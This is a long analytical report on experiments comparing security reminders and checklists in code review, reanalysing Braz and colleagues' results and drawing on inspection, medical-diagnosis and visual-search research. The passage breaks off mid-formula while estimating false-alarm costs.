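The researchers made both lists from OWASP's 78 items. The long list kept items that suited this kind of program, including one for each planted flaw. It also kept some that had nothing to do with the change, because real checklists contain those too. The tailored list kept only relevant items, so two of its seven questions led to a real flaw. The tool warned anyone who tried to submit a review with unanswered questions.

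Afterwards the researchers showed every reviewer the two flaws and asked whether they had found them, and why or why not. They used each reviewer's comments and checklist answers to decide whether a flaw had been found, and checked this against what the reviewer said. Reviewers with a checklist therefore had an extra place to record a flaw, which should have favoured the checklists if it made any difference.

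### What the reviewers found

The last column counts two chances per reviewer, one for each flaw.

| Instructions | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw | Finds out of all chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 8 of 66 (12%) |
| Reminder | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) | 44 of 82 (54%) |
| Reminder and long checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) | 36 of 70 (51%) |
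| Reminder and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) | 47 of 82 (57%) |

The paper says 61% of the people given the tailored checklist found the MD5 flaw, but its count of 28 out of 41 is 68%. The count fits the paper's totals, so the percentage must be wrong. The error obscures the only sign in the table that a checklist might have helped, which is that three more people found the flaw than in a reminder group of the same size.

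For the log flaw there is no such sign. The detection rate was 46% with the reminder alone and 46% with either list.

No one in the group without instructions found both flaws, while 43 of the other 117 reviewers did. Another 33 of those 117 found neither, even though the researchers had told them to look for security issues and most of them had a checklist with an item about each flaw.

### What "eight times" means

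The eightfold gain that Braz and colleagues report is an odds ratio, and the table gives a similar figure for the reminder alone:

- odds without instruction: 8 finds / 58 misses = 0.14
- odds with the reminder: 44 finds / 38 misses = 1.16
- odds ratio: 1.16 / 0.14 = about 8.4

The detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, or about 4.4-fold. If the reminder had made reviewers eight times as likely to find a given flaw, they would have found 97% of the flaws. The share of people who found at least one flaw rose only threefold, from 24% without instructions (8 of 33) to 72% in the other three groups combined (84 of 117).

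The 4.4 averages a 15-fold rise in the detection rate for the log flaw and an almost threefold rise for MD5. The 15-fold figure depends on a single find in the group without instructions, and a second find would have halved it. Percentage points are a more stable measure. The reminder added 43 points for the log flaw (95% confidence interval about 24 to 58) and 40 points for MD5 (about 17 to 57). Even the low ends of these intervals are large effects.

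The one person who found the log flaw without instructions worked at a bank. The bank sends emails warning about sensitive information, such as card numbers, ending up in logs, so in a sense this person had already been reminded.

Reviewers' explanations for their misses also suggest that the reminder worked by redirecting attention. Among people without instructions who missed the log flaw, the most common explanation was that they had been focusing on something other than security, which was mentioned nine times. In the reminder group, it was mentioned once. For the MD5 flaw, the most common explanation in both groups was lack of knowledge or experience, mentioned ten times without instructions and seven times with the reminder. This fits the researchers' 2021 experiment, in which many reviewers still missed a flaw after a warning.

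Some people without instructions might have stopped looking after finding one flaw because they assumed there was only one. To account for this, Braz and colleagues repeated their analysis as if everyone who found one flaw had found both. The effect of the instructions was still statistically significant.

### How much could the checklists have helped?

Neither checklist produced a statistically significant improvement over the reminder alone. Braz and colleagues conclude that a checklist "does not affect" how many vulnerabilities reviewers detect in a review focused on security. That conclusion is too strong, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a useful benefit.

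Their regression gives the following odds ratios for each checklist compared with the reminder alone, with 95% confidence intervals. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the checklist made no difference.

| | Log flaw | MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Long checklist | 1.28 (0.43 to 3.80) | 0.98 (0.32 to 3.01) |
| Tailored checklist | 1.18 (0.41 to 3.45) | 1.33 (0.44 to 4.07) |

With the reminder alone, 61% of reviewers found the MD5 flaw. An odds ratio of 0.44 would lower that to about 41%, and one of 4.07 would raise it to about 86%. The results are therefore compatible with the tailored checklist either reducing the number of reviewers who found the flaw by a third or reducing the number who missed it by nearly two-thirds.

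The regression adjusts for 15 other variables, such as experience and interruptions, which is a lot for 117 people. One of them is the time each person spent on the review. If a checklist helps by making people read for longer, adjusting for time removes part of the benefit the researchers were trying to measure. The unadjusted counts avoid both problems, but the odds ratio for the tailored list and MD5 is almost the same, at 1.38 (0.56 to 3.42).

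Combining the two checklist groups makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Of these 76 people, 46% found the log flaw and 63% found MD5, compared with 46% and 61% of those who got only the reminder. The 95% confidence interval for the difference a checklist made runs from about −19 to +19 percentage points for the log flaw and from −16 to +21 for MD5. A checklist therefore probably added much less than the 40 or so points that the reminder added, but it could still have added 10 or 15.

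A ten-point gain would be worthwhile, since reviewers would catch one more flaw in every ten. Researchers would need about 375 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 64%. The comparison between the reminder and the tailored list had 41 people in each group, which gives only about a 15% chance. Groups that small can reliably detect only gains of about 28 points or more.

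Braz and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 143 participants to detect an odds ratio of 1.5. They point out that this figure applied to the test of security instructions, not to the comparison of checklists, which had 117 participants. But from a starting point of 54%, an odds ratio of 1.5 means a rise to 64%, the same ten-point gain, and 143 people are far too few to detect it when comparing two groups.

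### The group that was missing

In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues suggest that teams keep to simple security instructions instead of adding something as complicated as a checklist. Everyone in their experiment who got a checklist also got the reminder, so the experiment can't show that a reminder works better than a checklist alone.

| | No checklist | Long checklist | Tailored checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
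| No reminder | 12% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder | 54% | 51% | 57% |

A checklist without a reminder might have done just as well. Someone who opens a code review and sees 22 questions about passwords, logs and error messages can work out that security matters. In three comments about the log flaw, reviewers credited the checklist with prompting them to look for vulnerabilities, even though they had already read the reminder.

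The experiment doesn't show what share of the flaws reviewers would find with only a checklist, and the advice to teams depends heavily on that figure. If it were 54%, a team could use either the checklist or the reminder and skip the other. If it were 30%, the reminder would be clearly better, perhaps because people answer the questions they are given and then stop.

Some older experiments compared giving people a checklist with giving them no particular instructions, but they tested for ordinary defects rather than vulnerabilities. Braz and colleagues' summary of these experiments shows conflicting results. Oladele and Adedayo found that students with a checklist found more problems in code inspections and raised half as many false alarms. Akinola and Osofisan also studied students but found no significant difference in efficiency. Studies of written software requirements by Lanubile and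 Visaggio and by Porter and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of defects people detected.

Another study, by Smarjov, looked at whether developers had filled in the OWASP checklist while building their software, and at the vulnerabilities later reported through HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws. Someone was 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability when the developers had not followed the checklist. But developers who fill in a security checklist probably take more care over security anyway. Those in the study were also writing the code rather than reviewing it, so they could fix a problem as soon as an item brought it to mind.

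The 2022 experiment also leaves out false alarms, so we can't tell how many harmless lines the reviewers reported along with the real flaws.

### How reviewers used the lists

Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 said it was helpful. Ten said they could find the vulnerabilities without it.

Reviewers who found the checklist helpful with the log flaw most often said that it made them recheck the code (eight mentions). "Did not see the data passed in the logger at first," wrote one, who went back to look after reading the checklist item. Another had already spotted the flaw but still liked having a reason to look at it again. In seven comments, reviewers said the checklist had pointed them to specific parts of the code.

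Supporters say a checklist should work this way, but the detection rate was no higher than with the reminder alone. If all eight people who commented about rechecking would have missed the flaw without a list, then the checklist groups would have found it only 36% of the time (27 of 76) without one, ten points below the reminder group. Perhaps the lists also led some people to miss the flaw, because they read less carefully when they expected a question to point out anything important. Or perhaps some of the eight would have noticed the log message on a second reading anyway and gave the list too much credit. With groups this small, the ten-point gap could also be due to chance.

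The checklist helped some reviewers with MD5 too. One hadn't noticed which algorithm the code used until the question made them think of MD5's problems. For another, the checklist did more than jog their memory. It prompted them to search the web to find out how strong MD5 was.

More often, the checklist made no difference. In fifteen comments, people who found the MD5 flaw said they already knew about it, so they didn't need the list. Among those who missed it, the most common reason the list hadn't helped was lack of knowledge, mentioned six times. One of them had considered the algorithm and "estimated during the review that it was a good choice".

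These two groups of comments help explain why the list added so little. An item about hash algorithms helps only reviewers who know that MD5 is unsafe, or are willing to look it up, but wouldn't think of it after a reminder alone. Many reviewers either knew enough to find the flaw without the list or too little to find it even with one. Four comments complained that the checklist wasn't specific enough about MD5.

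The log flaw is different, because reviewers needed little specialist knowledge to see that a password doesn't belong in a log. Those who missed it despite having a checklist mostly said they hadn't paid enough attention or had focused on something other than security. Their checklist had an item about this kind of problem, so they either didn't read the item properly or answered it without looking closely at the code.

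A few people admitted that they read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it. Braz and colleagues suggest that the problem may be how developers see checklists, and call for research on building them into review tools. Their tool required an answer to each question, or at least reminded people who skipped one, but a reviewer could meet that requirement by answering "irrelevant" to all 22 questions.

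### The people who gave up

Of the 522 people who opened the study, 165 finished it. The researchers excluded 15 of them after checking for unusually long or short reviews and for people who left no comments. The results therefore come from 150 people, or 29% of those who opened the study.

People who left at the welcome page, before they saw any instructions, don't bias the comparison, but people who left later could. For example, if 60 people get a checklist and 24 of them find a flaw, the same number as would have found it without the list, the true detection rate is 40%. If the long list of questions drives away 20 impatient people who would all have missed the flaw, the measured rate rises to 60% (24 of 40), even though the list didn't improve detection.

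The same thing could happen with the reminder. Developers who know little about security might see that the review is about vulnerabilities and close the page, so those who stayed would know more about security on average. Braz and colleagues don't report how many people dropped out of each group.

The reported details are mildly reassuring. The groups did not differ significantly in experience or working practices, although with so few people in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences. The groups were also fairly similar in size. If every participant who finished had an equal chance of being in any of the four groups, the sizes would be at least this uneven about 70% of the time.

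Dropout is unlikely to explain the whole effect of the reminder. If the reminder did nothing, about 118 people would have had to start in the reminder group for 25 of them to find the MD5 flaw, and the 77 who dropped out would all have to be people who missed it. Far less dropout could create or hide a gain of five or ten points from a checklist, which is the size of effect in dispute.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

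As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication. The code, checklists and instructions have been public since the paper came out, in *Data and Material for 'Less is More'* (2022), so another team could reuse them. A follow-up, *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), looked at how developers perceive security in code review but did not test the checklists again.

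The reminder has much better support, because other researchers have found similar effects. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) asked freelance developers to review code that stored passwords insecurely. Half got a prompt about security, which had a significant effect on whether they showed awareness of the problem. Almost half of all participants wanted to release the insecure code.

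These freelancers said they felt responsible for security, but they didn't focus on it in their reviews. This suggests that a reminder can help even people who already feel responsible for security. But the experiment had only 44 participants and no checklist group.

Results were similar for developers who were writing code instead of reviewing it. In *Replication* (2020), Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues repeated an earlier password experiment with freelancers, this time telling them that it was a study. Without a security prompt, 5 of 21 (24%) wrote a secure solution, compared with 15 of 22 (68%) with one. For reviewers of the MD5 code, the rise was from 21% to 61%.

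In these password studies, developers employed by companies wrote more secure code than students or freelancers, but a prompt made a difference to them too. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) concludes that students are a reasonable choice when a study compares one condition with another. Braz and colleagues' results may therefore apply beyond the people who clicked on their link. The password studies all involve storage, though, where the advice is unusually well known.

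An earlier experiment covers a wider range of flaws but has a weaker design. Oliveira, Rosenthal and colleagues (2014), in *It's the Psychology Stupid*, gave 47 people six short pieces of code, each with a different vulnerability, again without a checklist. Participants got no hint about security for the first two pieces. For the next two, the researchers asked whether the code could produce unexpected results, and for the last two they said it had a security flaw. 83% of participants thought that being told about a flaw had changed how they approached security. However, everyone got the hints in the same order, so the stronger hints always came after more practice.

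The closest recent study of checklists, *Assessing Vulnerability of Students' Programming Projects* (Andriulionis, Ramanauskaitė and Balvočienė, 2025), compared a short security checklist with a long one in an experiment with four university students who were building websites rather than reviewing code. That sample is too small to show which checklist works better, let alone whether either works better than a reminder.

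A replication large enough to compare a reminder alone with a reminder plus a checklist would need about 750 people, five times as many as Braz and colleagues had in total. If only 29% of those who opened the study produced usable results, about 2,600 people would have to open it. Adding a group with a checklist and no reminder would raise that number to roughly 3,900.

Other questions about how people find vulnerabilities need large samples too. Ivory, Towse and colleagues (2026) used simulations in *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots* to estimate how many people researchers would need to detect the influence of various personal characteristics. The estimates ranged from 63 for confidence in one's own solution to about 1,500 for experience in cybersecurity. They are rough, because the team created the simulated participants by adding random variation to the answers of 37 real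 ones.

Ivory and colleagues also suspected that some of their 37 participants, freelance programmers who worked online, had used AI, a problem that Braz and colleagues didn't have to worry about in 2022. On a short reasoning test, 78% of the participants got full marks, compared with 17% in the original research, and when Ivory and colleagues tried the questions on ChatGPT, it solved six out of seven. Anyone who repeats the code review experiment online will have to make sure that the reviewers are finding the flaws themselves.

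## When specific items help more than a general reminder

In the study by Braz and colleagues, many reviewers found the MD5 line once they knew the review was about security, but many others missed it even with a checklist. The reviewers' comments suggest that how much a reminder or a checklist helps depends on why a reviewer misses the flaw.

| What stops the reviewer | Security reminder | Checklist item |
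|---|---|---|
| They know about this kind of flaw but aren't looking for it | Helps | Helps if it makes them think about security |
| They are looking for flaws but forget to check this point | Little help | Helps if they can answer it from the code |
| They couldn't judge the code even if someone pointed to it | No help | No help unless the item states the missing fact |

Suppose 100 reviewers read a change with one security flaw. Twenty would find it without help. Another 40 know enough to find it but are thinking about other things, 10 would overlook it even while looking for security problems, and 30 wouldn't recognise it at all. A general reminder to look for security problems raises the number who find it from 20 to 60, and adding a checklist can raise it by at most 10 more. If all 100 were already looking for security problems, 60 would find the flaw without a reminder, so only the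 checklist could help, by adding up to 10.

These invented numbers resemble the MD5 results, so those results can't also test the account. Experiments on other kinds of code reading and on medical diagnosis can test it, although none of them used AI-written code. The account also makes failures easy to explain away, since anyone can say that a checklist failed because people lacked the knowledge to use it. The most useful experiments therefore measured how well people understood the code, or varied whether the answer was on the list.

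### Reading for ordinary defects

In most inspection experiments, all participants know they are supposed to find defects. Those who get no aid are therefore much like reviewers with a security reminder, except that they are looking for ordinary defects. If the account is right, good checklist items should help these participants a little.

In 1995, Porter, Votta and Basili published an experiment in which 48 graduate students inspected software requirements, the documents that describe what a program should do. Some students had no aid, some used a checklist, and others followed a scenario, a procedure for finding one class of fault. Members of a team using scenarios each followed a different one. The students with scenarios found the most faults, and those with a checklist did no better than those with no aid. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, by Porter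 and Votta, reports the same pattern among professional developers.

A scenario tells the reader what to ask and how to work out the answer, and it gives each person less to cover. If scenarios worked, that would fit the idea that an item is only useful if the reader can answer it. However, *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) used the original team's materials and found no advantage for scenarios. In a separate experiment, 59 students inspected software designs with a checklist or from an assigned point of view, and found about 70% of the defects either way.

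Checklists did better in an experiment on Java code. *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems* (Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, 2003) compared three ways of reading code. Sixty-nine third-year computer science students spent about 90 minutes looking for 14 defects. One group used a checklist that the researchers had written after two earlier experiments. Another wrote a short description of what each function did. The third followed a task, such as cancelling a flight booking, from one part of the program to the next.

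| Way of reading | Defects found, out of 14 | False alarms | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 7.3 | 3.4 | 72 |
| Describing each function | 6.2 | 3.2 | 77 |
| Following a task | 5.7 | 2.9 | 82 |

The differences in defects found could be due to chance (P = 0.09), and the number of false alarms did not differ significantly. The experiment also had no group without an aid, so we can't tell whether the checklist was better than a plain instruction to find defects. There is only an indirect hint that it was, because describing each function was about as good as reading with no aid in the researchers' previous experiment, with 64 students, and in this one the checklist group did somewhat better than the students who described functions.

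Eight of the 14 defects depended on code elsewhere in the program. The researchers give the example of a function of a few lines that checks whether an email address is registered, where the reader has to know what three other pieces of code do to tell whether it works. In the first of the earlier experiments, where nobody had an aid, defects like this tended to be the hardest to find. Dunsmore and colleagues concluded that describing each function seemed to work better than the checklist for these defects, even though the checklist group found the most defects overall.

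This fits the account fairly well. A reviewer can easily answer "Are all parameters used within a method?" ("method" is Java's term for a function) from the lines on the screen. Checking whether the function does the right thing may require reading much of the program, or knowing a rule that isn't in the code, as with the shop's invoices.

*Testing the value of checklists in code inspections* (Hatton, 2008), the largest of these studies, analysed 308 inspections by engineers working in industry and found no evidence that checklists significantly improved them. Individuals found about 53% of the faults on average, while teams of two found about 76%. The engineers knew they were looking for faults, so individuals presumably overlooked some they could have recognised. The second engineer evidently caught many of these, and a good checklist should have helped individuals find some too. The result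 therefore counts against the claim that specific items help people who are already looking for faults, unless the items covered the wrong things.

### Beginners and tired developers

Checklists have a better reputation in teaching. *Assessing the Students' Understanding and their Mistakes in Code Review Checklists* (Chong, Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn, 2021) explains that reading code for defects can overload students with little programming experience, and that a checklist directs them to the important issues. Braz and colleagues report that *The Effect of Checklist in Code Review for Inexperienced Students* (Rong, Li and colleagues, 2012) found evidence that checklists help guide students through a review, although the experiment was only partly controlled.

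This fits the account if the students knew enough to answer the questions but had no habit of asking them. Students may also know more about what to look for than teachers expect. Chong and colleagues collected 1,791 checklist questions from 394 students. The students could anticipate many possible defects, though Andriulionis and colleagues note that they still had misconceptions about code review. But a student who can write "Is every input checked?" may not be able to tell whether the code checks every input.

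An experiment with 70 developers at an outsourcing company in India is a better test because the researchers measured understanding separately. The developers looked for functional defects in three changes to jEdit, a text editor. One group had no aid. Another had an 18-item checklist that included at least one item relevant to each defect but didn't show where the defects were. A third had a "guided" version of the same checklist, which highlighted one piece of code at a time, showed only the items relevant to that piece, and made the developer tick them before moving on. The researchers hoped this would reduce mental load, the amount of working memory a task uses.

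Almost all the reviewers found few defects. The average was 12.5% of the defects in the small change, and 7.5% and 2.4% in the two large ones. In the hardest change, that is roughly one defect found for every four reviewers. Neither aid made a clear difference overall.

The developers also struggled to answer simple questions about what the code did, averaging 1.2 correct answers out of 2 for the small change, 1.5 out of 4 for the first large change and 1.4 out of 3 for the second. This supports the claim that neither kind of aid helps people who can't judge the code, because a developer who doesn't know what a function does can't tell whether it works correctly. Fatigue may also have contributed, since 39 of the developers had already worked for more than eight hours.

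One result doesn't fit this account, which predicts that a checklist will help least when people understand the code least. On the change where people found the fewest defects, those with the ordinary checklist found significantly more defects per minute than those with no aid, and reported lower mental load. But the researchers made 12 comparisons, testing two aids against no aid on three changes and two measures of performance. They counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, so they could expect about one significant result even if neither aid had any effect.

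The guided checklist seemed to help with the small change, but this effect disappeared after the researchers adjusted for stress, mental load and other factors. Developers who used the checklist took about half an hour longer on average, and the researchers suspect it gave them too little freedom to review in their own way. The results also gave little support to the theory about mental load, since developers who reported a higher load found more defects in the small change, perhaps because they were trying harder.

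### Lists of diseases and advice to slow down

Diagnosis is probably the medical task most like looking for vulnerabilities, because a doctor has to work out what could be wrong without a complete list of answers. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer et al., 2021) reports that doctors often miss a disease because they never consider it or settle too early on another one. The diseases a doctor has in mind also affect which tests they order and how they interpret the results.

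Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011) proposed both general and specific checklists in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*. With a general checklist, doctors pause and examine their own reasoning. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of research on diagnostic error, describes one called TWED, which prompts doctors to consider threats, other possible diagnoses, the evidence, and anything that may be swaying their judgement. Another, by Graber and colleagues, begins with ten reflective questions, according to *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors*, including whether there are any diagnoses the doctor must not miss. A specific checklist lists the diseases that could cause a symptom such as chest pain.

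By this report's definitions, a general checklist of this kind is closer to a reminder, because none of its items names a disease.

Kämmer and colleagues compared the two approaches in a randomised experiment with 90 advanced medical students, who each diagnosed six simulated patients on a computer. The control group had to give only a final diagnosis. Another group got a general prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them. A third group got the same prompt and a list of 17 diseases that could cause the patient's main complaint. For half of these students' cases, the researchers left the correct disease off the list.

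Students did better with the list than with the general prompt, but only when the list included the correct disease. They then chose that disease in 75% of cases, compared with 49% in the control group. When the list left it out, they were right in 43% of cases, a drop from the control group's rate small enough to be due to chance.

This is the clearest support for specific items in any of these experiments, because the same kind of list helped or failed to help depending on what was on it. The results also give a rough estimate of how often a list must include the correct disease to be useful. If it does so in a share *p* of cases, the expected share of correct diagnoses is 75% × *p* + 43% × (1 − *p*), which equals the control group's 49% when *p* is about 0.19. So even if the six-point drop is real, a list like this does more good than harm if it includes the correct disease in more than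 about one case in five.

The break-even point could be quite different for code review, because having the right item on the list probably helps less. An item that names the right disease gives a student the answer to choose, but a reviewer reminded about password hashing still has to find the code and judge it.

Other experiments show that specific lists don't always help doctors. In *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) gave 61 doctors 20 recordings of the heart's electrical activity to interpret. Half of the recordings came with details meant to mislead. Some doctors had a checklist about cognitive bias, some had one about the content of the recordings, and some had neither. Neither checklist produced significantly better diagnoses than no checklist, even for the misleading cases. With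 only 61 doctors, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from either.

*Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, covers four studies of checklists and also has mixed results. In two Canadian studies, checklists made cardiology diagnoses more accurate. One had experts use a checklist to verify a diagnosis, and the other used one to review a heart examination. In the third study, a symptom checklist made no difference compared with usual care. The fourth, in emergency medicine, concluded that checklists could prevent errors by adding possible diagnoses, but that staff needed to use them consistently.

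Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) reviewed a wider range of research in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*. They found that telling doctors to slow down or watch for their own biases had little effect on errors, while methods that got doctors to draw on relevant knowledge brought small but fairly consistent gains. This is consistent with the idea that people who already want the right diagnosis don't benefit much from being told to try harder.

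### Why a reminder is stronger in code review

General advice looks weak in diagnosis, but a security reminder made a large difference in the code review experiment. A likely reason is that the reminder gives reviewers a new question to ask, since they are often asking whether the code works and is easy to read. Doctors are already asking what is wrong with the patient, and advice to slow down or beware of bias is about how to answer that question.

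Braz and colleagues asked every reviewer in their experiment to take the review as seriously as possible, which was the closest the experiment came to telling people to "slow down." Reviewers who got no instruction about security still missed most of the flaws. Because every group got the request, we can't tell whether it helped, but it clearly didn't get most of these reviewers looking for vulnerabilities.

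A closer medical equivalent of the security reminder would be telling a radiologist who is checking an X-ray for a broken rib to look for tumours as well. If the account is right, this would help more than telling the radiologist to be careful, and a security reminder would do very little for a specialist whose job is to find vulnerabilities. An experiment that showed a large gain for such specialists would cast serious doubt on the account.

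Some evidence from code review suggests that a prompt matters most when people aren't already looking for the problem. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which reviewers saw an existing comment pointing out a bug. The comment served as a reminder of bugs that developers don't usually look for in their daily work.

But diagnosis and code review differ in other ways that could explain some of the gap. A reviewer who notices that something is wrong with a line can get credit for commenting on it, while a doctor has to choose the right disease from many candidates. Extra attention may therefore help reviewers more than doctors, even if both start out equally alert.

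### How long a list should be

Braz and colleagues cite Brykczynski's suggestion that people are less likely to read through a very long checklist. This is plausible, but their own experiment was too small to test it properly.

The number of items on a checklist can also be a poor measure of the work it involves. The checklist that Dunsmore and colleagues used had 18 questions, but readers had to answer 12 of them again for every function. For a class (a group of related functions and data) with ten functions, they would have to give 6 + 12 × 10 = 126 answers. A surgical team answers each of the 19 items on its checklist once per patient. A short security checklist can also require many answers if an item such as "Does the code check who is asking?" applies to every address at which a program accepts requests.

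A longer list did come out ahead in the experiment with four students by Andriulionis and colleagues, although it was too small to settle the question. Each student built a website for tracking sleep, then revised it with a security checklist:

| Student | Items on the list | Items followed | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 32 | 26 | 8 |
| C | 56 | 17 | 9 |
| D | 56 | 38 | 10 |

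The two students with the long list made 19 fixes in total, compared with 12 for the two with the short list. Both long-list students followed less than 70% of their items, but together they still followed more items than the short-list students. All four were improving their own code, where almost any item can prompt a fix. Most of a 56-item list will be irrelevant to a reviewer checking a small change to someone else's program.

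Irrelevant items waste time, and a reviewer who has answered "irrelevant" ten times in a row may give the eleventh question less thought. Tailoring the checklist to the change removes those items, but Kämmer's results show that whoever shortens the list may also remove the one item that mattered. Tailoring is safer when it is based on visible facts, such as whether the change affects how passwords are handled, than when it is based on a guess about which flaws are likely.

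Order may matter too. Fregnan and colleagues had 106 developers review a change to five files. The first and last files each contained a different bug, and half of the developers saw those two files swapped. One bug was a missing case, in which the code left level 2 members out of a discount meant for levels 2 to 4. The odds of finding this bug were 64% lower when it was in the last file. If half of reviewers would find it in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last. Position made no difference to whether developers found the other bug, a missing instruction that made the program charge the wrong amount for shipping.

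The researchers also looked at 219,476 proposed changes to 138 open-source projects and found that files shown later got fewer comments. These results concern files, but reviewers may well tire of a long list of questions in the same way, which would be a reason to put the most dangerous flaws first. A checklist might also counteract the neglect of later files, because an item about discounts would send the reviewer to the code for discounts wherever it was.

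### Whether a list narrows attention

A person with a list may stop looking for anything that isn't on it. Kämmer's students could have done this when the list left out the correct disease, but the drop from 49% to 43% is too small to show that they did.

There is some evidence from software that directing reviewers to one kind of fault doesn't make them miss others. In the 1995 experiment by Porter and colleagues, people with a scenario for one class of fault were no worse at finding other faults than people with a checklist or no aid. Fregnan and colleagues report that a comment about one bug didn't make reviewers overlook other kinds, although Spadini and colleagues had expected it to. But a list of 22 questions demands much more of a reviewer than a comment about a single bug, and leaves less time for the rest of the code.

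The experiment by Braz and colleagues can't show whether a security checklist narrows attention, because both checklists had an item for each planted flaw. To find out, someone could repeat it with a third flaw that no item covers, such as the missing check in the invoice code. If reviewers with a checklist found that flaw less often than reviewers with only a reminder, the checklist would be drawing attention away from it. They could also ask some reviewers to finish reading before they open the checklist, as Boorman's DO-CONFIRM format requires, and see whether those reviewers find the third flaw as often as the reminder-only group.

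## Would a reminder keep working in daily review?

In the experiments where a security reminder helped, people usually read it once and then did one task. A team that puts the same sentence at the top of its review form would show it to the same people hundreds of times a year. The effect could be smaller there, partly because a reminder that appears on every change doesn't suggest that a particular change has a security issue. In a study, when researchers say they are interested in security issues, a reviewer can guess that the code contains one, and the code that Braz and colleagues used contained two.

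Working reviewers also learn that most changes have no vulnerability, and they may stop noticing a message that never changes.

### Missing what is rarely there

Psychologists have studied rare targets mostly through visual search, in which people look at a picture and say whether it contains a particular object. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues cut the prevalence of targets (the share of pictures that contain one) from 50% to 1%. People missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

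*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained people, including radiologists and airport security officers, show the effect too. Their targets are often very rare. In North American breast screening, there are three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

Each kind of target can also be rare because there are many kinds. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Similarly,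 a code reviewer may see many security flaws over a career but very few of any one type.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated two possible causes of the extra misses. When targets are rare, people might become worse at telling them from other objects, or they might demand more evidence before reporting one. Rarity had a large effect (about 1.8 standard deviations) on how much evidence people demanded, but no clear effect on how well they could tell the objects apart. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true figure may be lower.

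If code review works the same way, a reviewer who hasn't seen a vulnerability for months might notice an odd line in a password function and let it pass. A reminder could make them more willing to flag it. But people who need less evidence to flag a problem also tend to raise more false alarms, and the reported results of the code review experiment don't include false alarms.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. A reminder might help with wandering attention too, if people still read it.

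### From pictures to code

Like a screening image, a code change stays in front of the reader until they decide to move on. But a reviewer can look straight at MD5 and see nothing wrong, while anyone would recognise a letter T. Code reviewers also look for ordinary bugs and untidy code, which are common, so they have more reason to stay alert than someone searching for a single rare object.

Feedback may be the biggest difference between the experiments and daily code review. Caruso and colleagues found that the rarity of targets had a larger effect when researchers told people after every picture whether they had been right. In recent experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they got this feedback. Code reviewers seldom find out whether they missed a vulnerability, so the laboratory figures could overstate how much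 rarity affects them.

On the other hand, the feedback that reviewers do get is mostly about false alarms, because authors soon tell them when they have questioned a harmless line. That could teach reviewers to keep quiet, although this is only a guess. The research on visual search gives good reason to expect reviewers to miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare, but not to expect that share to be four times as large.

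### A sentence people have already read

People respond less and less to something that keeps recurring, an effect called habituation. Most computer users have dismissed a familiar security warning without reading it. A reminder at the top of a review form is even easier to ignore, because reviewers don't have to click anything to dismiss it.

No published experiment appears to have shown the same reminder to the same code reviewers for weeks or months, so how quickly its effect would fade is unknown. Evidence from surgery is discouraging. British teams went through the post-operation checks in only 9% of observed operations, though those checks take more effort than reading a sentence.

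### What the extra false alarms could cost

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 changes, ten of which contain one vulnerability each. The figures below are illustrative, and only two come from an experiment.

| Input | Without reminder | With reminder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 10 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | Assumed |
| Detection rate | 12% | 54% | Measured by Braz and colleagues, on code that people wrote |
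| Sound changes that get a false alarm | 5% | 15% | Assumed |

The results follow directly:

- flaws caught: 10 × 12% = 1.2 without the reminder, and 10 × 54% = 5.4 with it
- false alarms: 990 × 5% = 49.5 without the reminder, and 990 × 15% = 148.5 with it

The team catches about four more flaws and handles about 99 more false alarms, or roughly 24 for each extra flaw. If an author needs ten minutes to deal with a false alarm, that adds up to about four hours for each extra flaw. That would be little time to spend catching a hole that exposes customers' records, but a lot for a flaw that nobody could exploit.

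The reminder would also make the reports slightly more reliable, raising the share that are real from about one in 42 to about one in 28. But an author who has just looked into 20 harmless lines may not give the next report much thought.

The number of extra false alarms for each extra flaw is

(1 − *p*) / *p* × (rise in false alarm rate) / (rise in detection rate),

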